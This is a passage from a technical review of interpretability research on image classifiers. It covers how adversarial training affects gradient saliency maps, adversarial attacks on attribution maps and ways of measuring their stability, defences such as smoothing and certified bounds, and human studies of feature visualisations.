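| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

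Adversarially trained models score higher than standard ones in only three of the six comparisons, although Bhusal and colleagues write that they typically do. One comparison is a tie, and the standard model scores slightly higher in the other two.

The scores are an average fall in the model's output, and they are also not normalised for the range that each network could reach. Choosing images that all three networks classify correctly gives them the same starting accuracy but not the same confidence. Low confidence could lower a network's score if the output is a probability, because the probability has less room to fall, or raise it if the output is accuracy, because the network will change its answer sooner.

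Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 90% to 80% on Fashion-MNIST, from 91% to 81% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to 71% on ImageNette. The ImageNette network is a weak example of adversarial training, because its accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 12.2%.

The evidence on sparsity is more consistent. The Gini index is higher when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. With the plain gradient, it rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette. Adding noise to the images also changed the maps less.

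However, a different measure of stability got worse in all six comparisons. Relative output stability takes the proportional change in the map and divides it by the change in the logits, so lower is better. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps sparser at the cost of this kind of stability. The formula could produce that result by itself. Suppose a small change to the image alters a standard network's map by 40% and its logits by 0.2, and alters an adversarially trained network's map by 20% and its logits by 0.05:

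$$\frac{0.4}{0.2} = 2, \qquad \frac{0.2}{0.05} = 4$$

The second map is twice as stable but scores twice as badly, because adversarial training stabilized the logits even more. Sparse maps are also at a disadvantage because they contain many attributions close to zero, where a change from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as 200%.

The smoothing block improved relative output stability in all six comparisons, but it also added a trainable layer. A control with that layer but no blur would show how much of the improvement comes from the blur. The plain gradient also scored higher on ROAD with smoothing, but that may be partly because ROAD favours compact maps.

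### Looking trustworthy

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students didn't know which network had produced each map, and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is sufficient to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
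| I trust the classification, based on this explanation | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the smoothed network's maps the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard network's. This is good evidence that the smoothed and adversarially trained networks' maps look better. But the standard networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on both datasets in the survey, and the students trusted them least, so clearer maps can lead people to trust a less accurate model. The survey didn't test whether the maps helped anyone predict what a network would do, which would be closer to a test of faithfulness.

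### Why the gradients look cleaner

Researchers have proposed several reasons why adversarial training cleans up gradients, and each reason has different implications for faithfulness.

**Fragile features.** Wang and colleagues credit Ilyas and colleagues (2019) with the idea that standard networks use non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the class but that an imperceptible change can reverse. Suppose a score adds up one object pixel, which averages 0.5 for the correct class, and 100 background pixels, which average 0.02 each. On ordinary images the background contributes 2 points and the object 0.5. An attacker who can lower every pixel by 0.03 changes these contributions to

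$$100 \times (0.02 - 0.03) = -1, \qquad 0.5 - 0.03 = 0.47$$

The background now counts against the correct class, so adversarial training would remove it from the score and keep the object. This account explains both the cleaner maps and the lower accuracy, since the background was useful. If it is right, some of the speckle in the standard network's maps correctly shows what the network uses. The main problem with this account is that Nourelahi and colleagues found that only gradient methods localise better.

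**Slopes away from natural images.** Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, which researchers call the data manifold. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients look natural when a model is more robust to changes that leave this manifold than to changes along it. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the data, and compare

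$$f_{\text{standard}} = 11x_1 - 9x_2, \qquad f_{\text{adversarial}} = x_1 + x_2$$

Both models give the same output when the two pixels are equal, as they are in every natural image. But changing each pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the standard model's output by 2 and the other model's by 0.2, so adversarial training favors the equal weights. It therefore changes the gradient from $(11, -9)$ to $(1, 1)$ without changing the output on any natural image.

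This account explains why gradient maps could improve while other methods show no change in which parts of the input the network uses. It also applies beyond adversarial training, since Srinivas and Bordt report the same property in networks trained with a penalty on large gradients and in networks smoothed with random noise. They measure how natural a gradient looks by its similarity to the gradients of generative models. Their results support the account of why the maps look better but don't test whether the maps are faithful.

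They also distinguish three levels of robustness. With too little robustness, the gradients remain noisy. At a middle level, the model behaves like an ideal classifier for the data. Too much robustness suppresses even changes that matter for the class. The best attack strength for training would then lie in the middle.

**Nearby decision boundaries.** Wang and colleagues start from the surface where a network's prediction switches from one class to another. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to this boundary, so it shows the most direct way to change the decision. A ReLU network has a boundary made of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an image may have little to do with the nearest piece. If the gradient $g$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and the nearest piece is at $x'$ with perpendicular direction $n$, then

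$$\lVert n - g(x)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Adversarial training tends to make $\lambda$ smaller, so the gradient should describe the boundary better. But the training is also meant to push the boundary further away. If $\lambda$ falls from 10 to 2 and the distance rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the limit stays at 1, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the gradient at each image and the gradient at the nearest boundary they could find. On ImageNet, this distance fell from 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50 to 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. Some of this fall may only reflect smaller gradients. For example, the vectors $(10, 0)$ and $(6, 8)$ are 8.9 apart. Dividing both by 20 reduces the distance to 0.45 but doesn't change the angle between them, so comparing angles would avoid the problem.

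Their localisation scores also allow a direct test. If the standard network's gradient looks noisy because it misses the boundary, taking the gradient at the boundary should fix it. These are the shares of attribution inside the object's box:

| Method | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, at the image | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Plain gradient, at the boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 |
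| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, from the boundary | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Moving to the boundary does not improve the plain gradient. For Integrated Gradients, it closes 0.04 of the 0.15 gap between the networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of boundary isn't enough and that maps should combine several. They also found that the standard network's gradients localised better on images where those gradients were closer to the boundary's gradient (correlation 0.46). Boundaries may therefore explain part of the difference, but the table suggests that most of it has another cause.

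Bhusal and colleagues link stable gradients to lower curvature, using a single-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient, $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, always points in the same direction, so the order of the pixels in an explanation map never changes. The analysis shows why the map's overall strength would change less between similar images, but not why a deep network's map would highlight different pixels after adversarial training.

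### Attack strength and seeds

The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,400 photographs of skin lesions with attacks of different strengths. They judged the explanation maps by eye because they considered the available perturbation tests unsuitable for adversarially trained models.

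Gradient maps looked clearest at adversarial training strengths of about 3 to 5 and became very noisy from 8 upwards, which fits the idea that a model can be too robust. On one photograph, the map for a network trained at strength 1 mostly marked hairs, and at higher strengths the marks moved to the lesion.

Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best attack strength. This is hard to judge because the maps in their study also changed noticeably when they repeated the training with different seeds and kept everything else the same. With one network per strength, an apparent effect of strength could be due to the seed. Even if strength had no effect, one of the networks would happen to give the clearest map of each image.

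The best strength also depended on the explanation method. Occlusion maps looked coherent at 4.5 but not at 3.5, and Grad-CAM isolated the lesion only at 1.5. A real optimum should produce a smoother pattern, so the obvious next step is to run several seeds at each strength.

They also tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by freezing the early layers of an adversarially trained network and continuing ordinary training on the later ones. Retraining roughly the second half of the network raised accuracy by 3% and reduced the noise in the gradient maps. This suggests that clean gradients depend mainly on robust early layers, but ruling out an effect of training length would require a control with the same amount of extra adversarial training.

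### A matched comparison

Finding out whether adversarial training itself improves explanations at a given accuracy requires networks that match on accuracy and confidence.

Confidence is the easier of the two to match. Dividing a network's logits by the same number $T$ before the softmax changes its confidence but not its predictions. If one of ten logits is 4 and the others are 0, the top class has a probability of 0.86. With $T = 2$, this falls to 0.45. Maps that explain the logit only change in scale, so the pixel ranking stays the same. A study could choose $T$ so that both networks have the same mean confidence on the same images, then normalise each network's deletion scores by the scores of its best and worst possible pixel rankings.

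Accuracy is harder to match because every way to match it changes something else. Stopping a standard network early shortens its training, and giving it fewer images changes what it can learn. A study could use both approaches and trust only results that appear with both. It could also use more accurate networks that keep some robustness, such as those trained with AdvProp or partly retrained.

To separate the explanations for cleaner gradients, the study would then alter the standard network's maps and see what closes the remaining gap:

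| If gradients look cleaner because of | Then the gap should close after |
|---|---|
| Less noise | Blurring the standard network's maps, or averaging them over noisy copies |
| Slopes away from natural images | Keeping only the part of the gradient that points along natural images |
| Better alignment with boundaries | Taking the gradient at the nearest boundary |
| Different features | None of these changes |

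The last row needs a separate test of the networks' behaviour. If a standard network relies on faint background patterns, replacing the background with one from another photograph should change its output more than its adversarially trained partner's. This test doesn't use an explanation method, so it can show whether cleaner maps reflect a change in the network's features. Because the claim is about training, the study would need several pairs per architecture, trained with different seeds.

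## Do attacks on explanations expose the method or the model?

Adversarial training makes gradient maps look cleaner, but an attack on the explanation can change even a clean map while leaving the predicted class the same. This change may come from the network rather than the explanation method, because a map that describes a network accurately has to change wherever the network's behaviour does. Studies nonetheless often report the size of the change as a weakness of the method.

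### The attack as an optimisation problem

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, formulated the attack as

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the map of image $x$, $D$ measures how much two maps differ, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. The attack takes up to 300 small steps that increase $D$ and returns the image whose map changed most, among those that kept their original class. One version lowers the attributions of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raises the attributions in a region the attacker chooses.

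The attacks altered 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. The explanation methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. The attacks drastically changed the maps from all three methods, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack. On a photograph of a trailer truck, for example, a change of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 moved the highlighted area in all three maps to a cloud above the truck.

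As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 8 levels at each pixel. Fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph would share only about 2%, so the noisy maps kept some information, and their overall shape hardly changed. Still, random noise alone would have caused much of the drop in overlap seen after an attack.

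Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the difference between the maps to the network rather than to a flaw in the explanation methods. The gradient correctly measures the network's slopes at both the original and the altered image.

### When a correct gradient has to change

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new map in advance. For a target map $\phi^t$, they searched for the change $\delta$ that minimises

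$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps all the network's outputs close to their original values, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. For each of six explanation methods, they altered 100 photographs so that VGG-16's maps of them resembled the maps of other photographs. For instance, a picture of a dog got a map like that of a cat picture. None of the predicted classes changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. Neither study attacked Grad-CAM, although Sarpong and Commey's summary of the two studies' results includes it.

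Their explanation is geometric. All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images $p$ and $p_0$ along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby. The bound holds for smooth networks. A ReLU network has kinks, where the curvature has no limit.

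The function $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ has such a kink where the two inputs are equal. Its output is 1.01 at both $(1.01, 1.00)$ and $(1.00, 1.01)$, but two of these three maps reverse completely:

| Method | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| SHAP, baseline of zeros | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |

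A gradient map that stayed the same would be wrong for one of the inputs. SHAP barely changes because it also includes what each feature would contribute without the other. On a linear model, none of the three methods would show a reversal. Stability therefore depends on both the method and the model. The kink in the model makes the reversal possible, and what the method measures determines whether it appears in the map.

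*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that networks with more sharply curved decision boundaries also tend to have predictions that are easier to attack. Decision boundaries differ from the surfaces of equal output in the bound above, but training that smooths one may smooth the other. More stable maps in a robust network may therefore reflect a smoother network rather than a better explanation. Still, fragile maps and fragile predictions aren't the same weakness. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest can be nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest.

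### How far did the map move?

Many studies measure the change in a map by top-$k$ overlap. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels before the attack and $T_k$ the set after it, the score is

$$\frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

The top-1 overlap is 0 whether the highest-ranked pixel moves one place to the right or to the opposite corner, but a person looking at the two heatmaps would not see the one-pixel shift.

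*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) proposes counting a pixel as a match if it lies within $w$ pixels of one of the original top $k$. With $w = 1$, the shifted peak gets a perfect score. On pictures of digits and clothing, this tolerance raised the score of Integrated Gradients after an attack from about 40% to over 90%. The paper also tests choosing top pixels that are spread out. For one photograph of a flower, the same attack leaves an overlap of 0.14 by the usual measure, 0.40 with a tolerance of 2 pixels, and 0.95 when the top pixels are also spread out.

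But a tolerant score can be high by chance. With $w = 3$, each top pixel covers a square of 49 pixels. If the top 1,000 pixels are scattered at random over a photograph of $224 \times 224 = 50{,}176$ pixels, the chance that any given pixel falls inside at least one square is about

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{49}{50{,}176}\Big)^{1000} \approx 0.62$$

Two unrelated maps with scattered peaks would therefore score about 0.62. Keeping the selected pixels apart would raise the score further, because their squares would overlap less.

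The choice of score affects conclusions about training too. Kamath and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet photographs and compared the maps of a standard ResNet-50 with those of an adversarially trained one. The standard network comes first in each cell:

| Method | Top-$k$ overlap | Overlap within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
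| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.23 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.97 |

Adversarial training makes two of the six methods more stable by the first score and four by the second. Kamath and colleagues conclude that its advantage on small datasets disappears on large ones, but on ImageNet, whether it helps or hurts stability depends on both the method and the score. The comparison also has only one network of each kind. For the adversarially trained network, GradientSHAP and Input×Gradient match to within 0.0001 on both scores. That may be an error, since the closely related Integrated Gradients doesn't match them.

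Most of the tolerant scores are only slightly above 0.62. LRP scores just 0.25 on the standard network, probably because its top pixels are clustered and their squares cover little of the image. The tolerant score can therefore favour scattered maps, whereas the retraining tests favoured compact ones.

In a survey, 70% of answers agreed with the tolerant score, but the way answers were counted favoured that score. People looked at the maps of an image before and after a perturbation. Kamath and colleagues counted an answer as agreement if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both related to the image, or preferred the map of the perturbed image. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-$k$ overlap.

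### The same class with a different output

Most attacks only have to preserve the predicted class, so they can change its logit considerably. If an attack lowers the logit from 10 to 6, the sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions must also fall by 4 to satisfy completeness, and this correct change lowers the method's stability score.

Some attacks make large changes of this kind likely. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) designed one that shortens its steps near the decision boundary, so it can come arbitrarily close without crossing it. An image that the network originally classified with near certainty could end up almost tied between two classes. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this problem by penalising changes in the outputs.

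Attacks on text replace words, and the new words can add evidence for the class. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news item about Intel's new wi-fi chips. The attack replaces "new" with "wireless" and makes a few other changes, and the classifier's confidence in "Sci/Tech" rises from 0.78 to 0.95. Some of the change in the map is therefore probably correct.

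They also object that earlier studies ignored how much an attack changed the text. Their score divides the change in the map by the change in the text:

$$\max_{\tilde{s}}\; \frac{d\big(\phi(s), \phi(\tilde{s})\big)}{d_{\text{text}}(s, \tilde{s})}$$

The score's numerator is $(1 - \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the maps of the original text $s$ and the altered text $\tilde{s}$. One version of the denominator uses a language model's estimate of how similar the two texts are in meaning. A higher score means a less stable map.

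For the Intel item, two attacks changed the map almost equally, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.28, but they scored 20 and 4 because the second changed the meaning more. Dividing by text distance is a useful correction, but it makes the score very sensitive to small errors in that distance. If the map changes by 0.5, a text distance of 0.02 gives a score of 25 and 0.01 gives 50. The score therefore depends heavily on the language model that measures similarity.

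### Failed attacks and weak controls

A map may also look stable because the attack was poor. To change a gradient map, the attacker needs the slope of the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the attack gets stuck. Both Ghorbani and Dombrowski therefore calculated the steps on a copy of the network with a smooth function in place of ReLU, then tested the altered images on the original. Methods that use random masks or select a top group of pixels cause similar difficulties.

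Optimising for the score doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-$k$ attack to minimise their tolerant overlap, but the new attack was weaker than the old one even by that measure. Although one successful attack is enough to show that a map is unstable, a map that survives an attack may still change under a better one.

An attack designed for one method can also fail on another. When Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the explanation method, the map of an attacked image went back to roughly what it was before the attack. If a study creates attacked images with the plain gradient and then tests SmoothGrad on them, SmoothGrad has an unfair advantage. It would be fairer to attack each method separately with the same number of steps and restarts, then test every method on every set of attacked images.

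Many benchmarks use random perturbations rather than an attack. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses 50 to estimate max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the input is perturbed within a fixed limit. *FRInGe* (2026) uses ten and divides each change by the size of the perturbation. It acknowledges that this isn't a worst-case bound.

A worst-case perturbation can change a map far more than a random one. Suppose the change in a map depends on the sum of the changes to all $d$ pixel values, each of which may rise or fall by $\epsilon$. An attacker can give all the changes the same sign, for a sum of $d\epsilon$. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so the attack is about $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$ times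 as strong as a typical random perturbation. The largest of 50 random sums is only about 2.5 times the typical size.

The limits also vary between studies:

| Study | Largest change to one value | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 8 of 255 levels, about 0.03 | Up to 300 attack steps |
| Kamath and colleagues, digits | 0.3 | Attacks and random noise |
| Kamath and colleagues, flowers | 8 of 255 levels, about 0.03 | Attacks and random noise |
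| *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* | 0.1 | 50 random perturbations |
| *FRInGe* | 0.02 | 10 random perturbations |

Even equal limits on perturbation size may not be comparable, because some software rescales pixel values before they reach the network. A graph of stability against perturbation size, with random noise plotted for comparison, would be more informative than a single score.

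### Comparing only inputs with similar logits

Kiourti and colleagues tried to remove the network's contribution from stability scores. They argue that a network doesn't necessarily treat two images as similar just because they look alike. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value changed the predicted class for about half the copies of an image. Noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%.

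In their proposal, an altered image $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class and $\delta$ and $\rho$ are limits on the two differences. Output similarity-based robustness is the average distance $\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\|_2$ between the maps of $x$ and of such images, so lower is better.

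They trained a separate generative adversarial network to produce images similar to each original. The generator creates images from random numbers, and a second network is trained to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original. Other terms in the generator's loss are meant to preserve the class and keep the logit within $\delta$. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

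The printed formula for the logit term contradicts its purpose. With $\delta = 5$, it gives a penalty of 5 to an image with exactly the original logit and no penalty to one whose logit is 8 lower. Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images stay within the limit, so the formula may be a misprint.

Kiourti and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they compared a well-trained network with one trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the two networks reached 83.9% and 56.9% accuracy. An existing sensitivity score ranked the methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the other. The new score ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset, which they take as evidence that it measures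 the method independently of the model.

The unchanged order is weak evidence for that claim. The score doesn't rescale the maps, so dividing all of a method's attributions by 10 would make the method look ten times as stable. If some methods always produce larger numbers than others, the order could stay the same for that reason alone. The older sensitivity score, as the paper defines it, has the same weakness, but the order under that score did change, so scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Repeating the comparison with every map scaled to the same length would show how much scale matters.

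The condition on the logit is also looser than it appears. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a large $\delta$, so in practice the main limit is that the predicted class must not change, as in the older attacks. The condition covers only the predicted class's logit, which is just part of the output. If the top two logits go from 10 and 2 to 10 and 9, the output counts as unchanged under the definition, although the top class's probability, computed from these two logits alone, falls from over 0.99 to 0.73.

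The correct ranking of methods can differ between models. The plain gradient is as stable as SHAP on a linear model but much less stable than SHAP near the kink of $\max(x_1, x_2)$. A score that always ranked the methods in the same order would hide this difference.

A more direct way to find the cause is to measure the network's behaviour before and after the attack without using an explanation method. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1.01, 1.00)$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 0.01 and setting $x_2$ to zero doesn't change it. At $(1.00, 1.01)$, these effects swap. Each effect has changed by only 0.01, while the slopes have reversed. The method would therefore mislead someone who reads the gradient map as a guide to deletion, even though the map gives the model's slopes correctly. For photographs, a study could take a network trained to handle missing patches, delete the same patches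 from the original and the attacked image, and check whether the change in the effects of deletion matches the change in the map.

### Defences that change the network

Training a network differently can make its maps more stable. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proposed training objectives that keep Integrated Gradients maps stable when the input changes slightly. Kamath and colleagues found that networks trained this way had more stable maps than a standard network, by both top-$k$ overlap and the tolerant score. The explanation method was the same for both kinds of network, so the difference in stability comes from the network.

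Whether adversarial training alone makes maps more stable depends on the set-up. Kamath and colleagues found that it made Integrated Gradients maps more stable on small datasets, including digits. Levine and colleagues also used digits but found almost no benefit for the plain gradient. After an attack, the overlap was 58.5% with adversarial training and 57.3% without it. They compared the top quarter of the pixels instead of the top 100, and their attack limited the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. When they trained a network with a direct penalty on changes in the map, the overlap exceeded 80%.

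Even the learning rate, which sets the step size in training, can affect stability. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, derive under simplifying assumptions that a higher learning rate leads to a less sharply curved network. They also report more stable gradient maps at higher learning rates in experiments on several architectures. Training with methods that directly reduce curvature takes about four times as long. A study that credits such a method with stable maps should check whether a different learning rate would have the same effect.

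The benefit often didn't carry over to maps made from attention weights. Softmax attention makes a layer's weights add up to 1. If a layer can put all its weight on one of four patches, an attack could move the weights from $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, but it can barely move weights that have to stay close to $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a high learning rate allows attention to become more concentrated and therefore less stable. When they replaced softmax attention with a version whose weights needn't add up to 1, the benefit returned. The same change in training can make one kind of map more stable and another less stable.

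### Defences that change the map

Smoothing leaves the network alone but changes what the map describes. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with the softplus function when they compute the explanation:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A large $\beta$ gives nearly the original ReLU, and a small one rounds off the kink. Their curvature bound is proportional to $\beta$, and they found that values around 1 work well.

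The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Replacing ReLU with softplus at $\beta = 1$ gives slopes of about $(0.502, 0.498)$ at $(1.01, 1.00)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$ at $(1.00, 1.01)$, so the reversal almost disappears. But the smoothed function outputs 1.70 at both inputs, while the original outputs 1.01. The stable map correctly describes the smoothed function, and a separate test is needed to show how well it describes the original.

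An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this but report that smoothed maps are still substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but required more computation.

A certified bound goes further and guarantees that no attack within a given limit can change the map by more than a stated amount. Levine and colleagues use maps that average the results from many noisy copies of an image, with values between 0 and 1. If a pixel has the value $h$, no change with a Euclidean length of at most $\rho$ can rank it below a pixel whose value is at most

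$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(h) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho = 0.03$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $h = 0.9$, the result is 0.84, leaving aside the error from using a limited number of copies. A pixel with a value of 0.9 will therefore stay ahead of every pixel that starts below 0.84.

For ordinary SmoothGrad, rescaled to fit this range, the guarantee was almost useless. With the usual 50 noisy copies, it requires a gap of 0.79 between two pixels' values just to account for sampling error. Levine and colleagues increased the number of copies to 8,192, but the bounds were still too weak. They then changed how the map is made. In each noisy copy, the highest-ranked pixels get a 1 and the rest get a 0, and the map is the average of these values. The guarantees for this new method were useful, but they don't apply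 to SmoothGrad.

The certified limit is also tiny. A change with a Euclidean length of 0.03, spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values, alters each value by about 0.02 brightness levels. Changing every value by 8 levels, as Ghorbani and colleagues allowed, produces a length of about 12, or 400 times the certified limit.

### Stable maps that explain nothing

A constant map is perfectly stable by every measure, so no certified bound can improve on it. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the constant map $(0.5, 0.5)$ looks like a good explanation near $(1, 1)$, where SHAP gives almost the same values. The constant map also gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ at $(3, 0)$, although $x_1$ determines the whole output there and setting $x_2$ to zero changes nothing.

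Useful maps can score worse on stability than less informative ones. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable of their methods but the least faithful, while Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient were less stable and more faithful. Nielsen and colleagues point out that a map's consistency doesn't show how important its highlighted pixels are to the model.

A method that returns a constant map always fails against the opposite attack, which changes the prediction while keeping the explanation the same, because its map never changes. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes such attacks and notes that theoretical guarantees mostly cover attacks that preserve the prediction. A study should therefore test both kinds of attack.

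Neither test protects against manipulation of the model itself, which can also distort feature visualisations. Maps from a manipulated model may mislead even when they are stable under small changes to the input.

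## Do the same confounds affect explanations of a network's internal units?

An attribution map explains one prediction. Other methods try to explain what a part of the network does in general, such as what makes a single filter respond or which components a language model uses to complete a certain kind of sentence. Researchers judge these explanations by whether someone can use them to predict the part's behaviour, or by how the network performs after researchers replace its other parts. Both kinds of score depend on choices outside the network, and several confounds from attribution research also affect these scores, in a different form.

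### Where a feature visualisation gets its looks

Feature visualisation usually works by activation maximisation, which adjusts an image's pixels to increase

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for the image $x$. The regulariser $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, point out that the images look noisy without such help. Many programs also shift and rotate the image at random during the search.

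The regulariser can make an image look natural even if the unit prefers something else. Take two invented units that look at two neighbouring pixels, with values from −1 to 1, and a penalty of 10 times the squared difference between the pixels:

| Unit | Best image without the penalty | Best image with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $5x_1 - 3x_2$ | (1, −1) | (1, 0.85) |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

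The unit $5x_1 - 3x_2$ responds most strongly to a sharp edge, with an activation of 8. Its regularised image is almost evenly bright and produces an activation of only 2.45. Someone who saw only the regularised images would conclude that both units detect bright areas.

Regularisers become a confound when a study compares networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, note that researchers tuned the usual settings mainly for GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network. Another network's images could look worse simply because the settings suit it less. To reduce this problem, Zimmermann and colleagues stopped each search at a comparable level of activation and adjusted one regulariser for each model. They did not revisit the other choices, which may still favour GoogLeNet.

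### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

To measure whether the images help, Borowski and colleagues showed people reference images that activate a unit of Inception V1 very strongly or very weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. In an experiment with ten people, participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with reference photographs. Without references they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could not reliably pick the right answer from the new photographs alone.

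Photographs may have scored higher because the references and the test pictures came from the same set of photographs, rather than because photographs show the unit's preferred feature more accurately. If the references show dogs, a participant can pick the dog without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, ears or a patch of brown. A synthetic image might isolate the fur but make the match harder to see. The test measures how well people predict responses to photographs, which is what Borowski and colleagues wanted to know.

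Published examples of feature visualisations tend to show units that authors found easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues compared such hand-picked units with random ones and found a small, non-significant advantage for the hand-picked units ($p = 0.18$ for synthetic images). With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The number of reference images mattered more. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy with a single reference image was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

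### Comparing nine vision models

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the same kind of test on nine vision models, with more than 1,900 online participants. They drew 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit. When participants had photographs as references, their accuracy was around 80% for all the models, and most differences between models were not significant. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that larger models and datasets do not make single units easier to understand.

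Their comparisons change more than one factor at a time:

| Networks compared | Factor of interest | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
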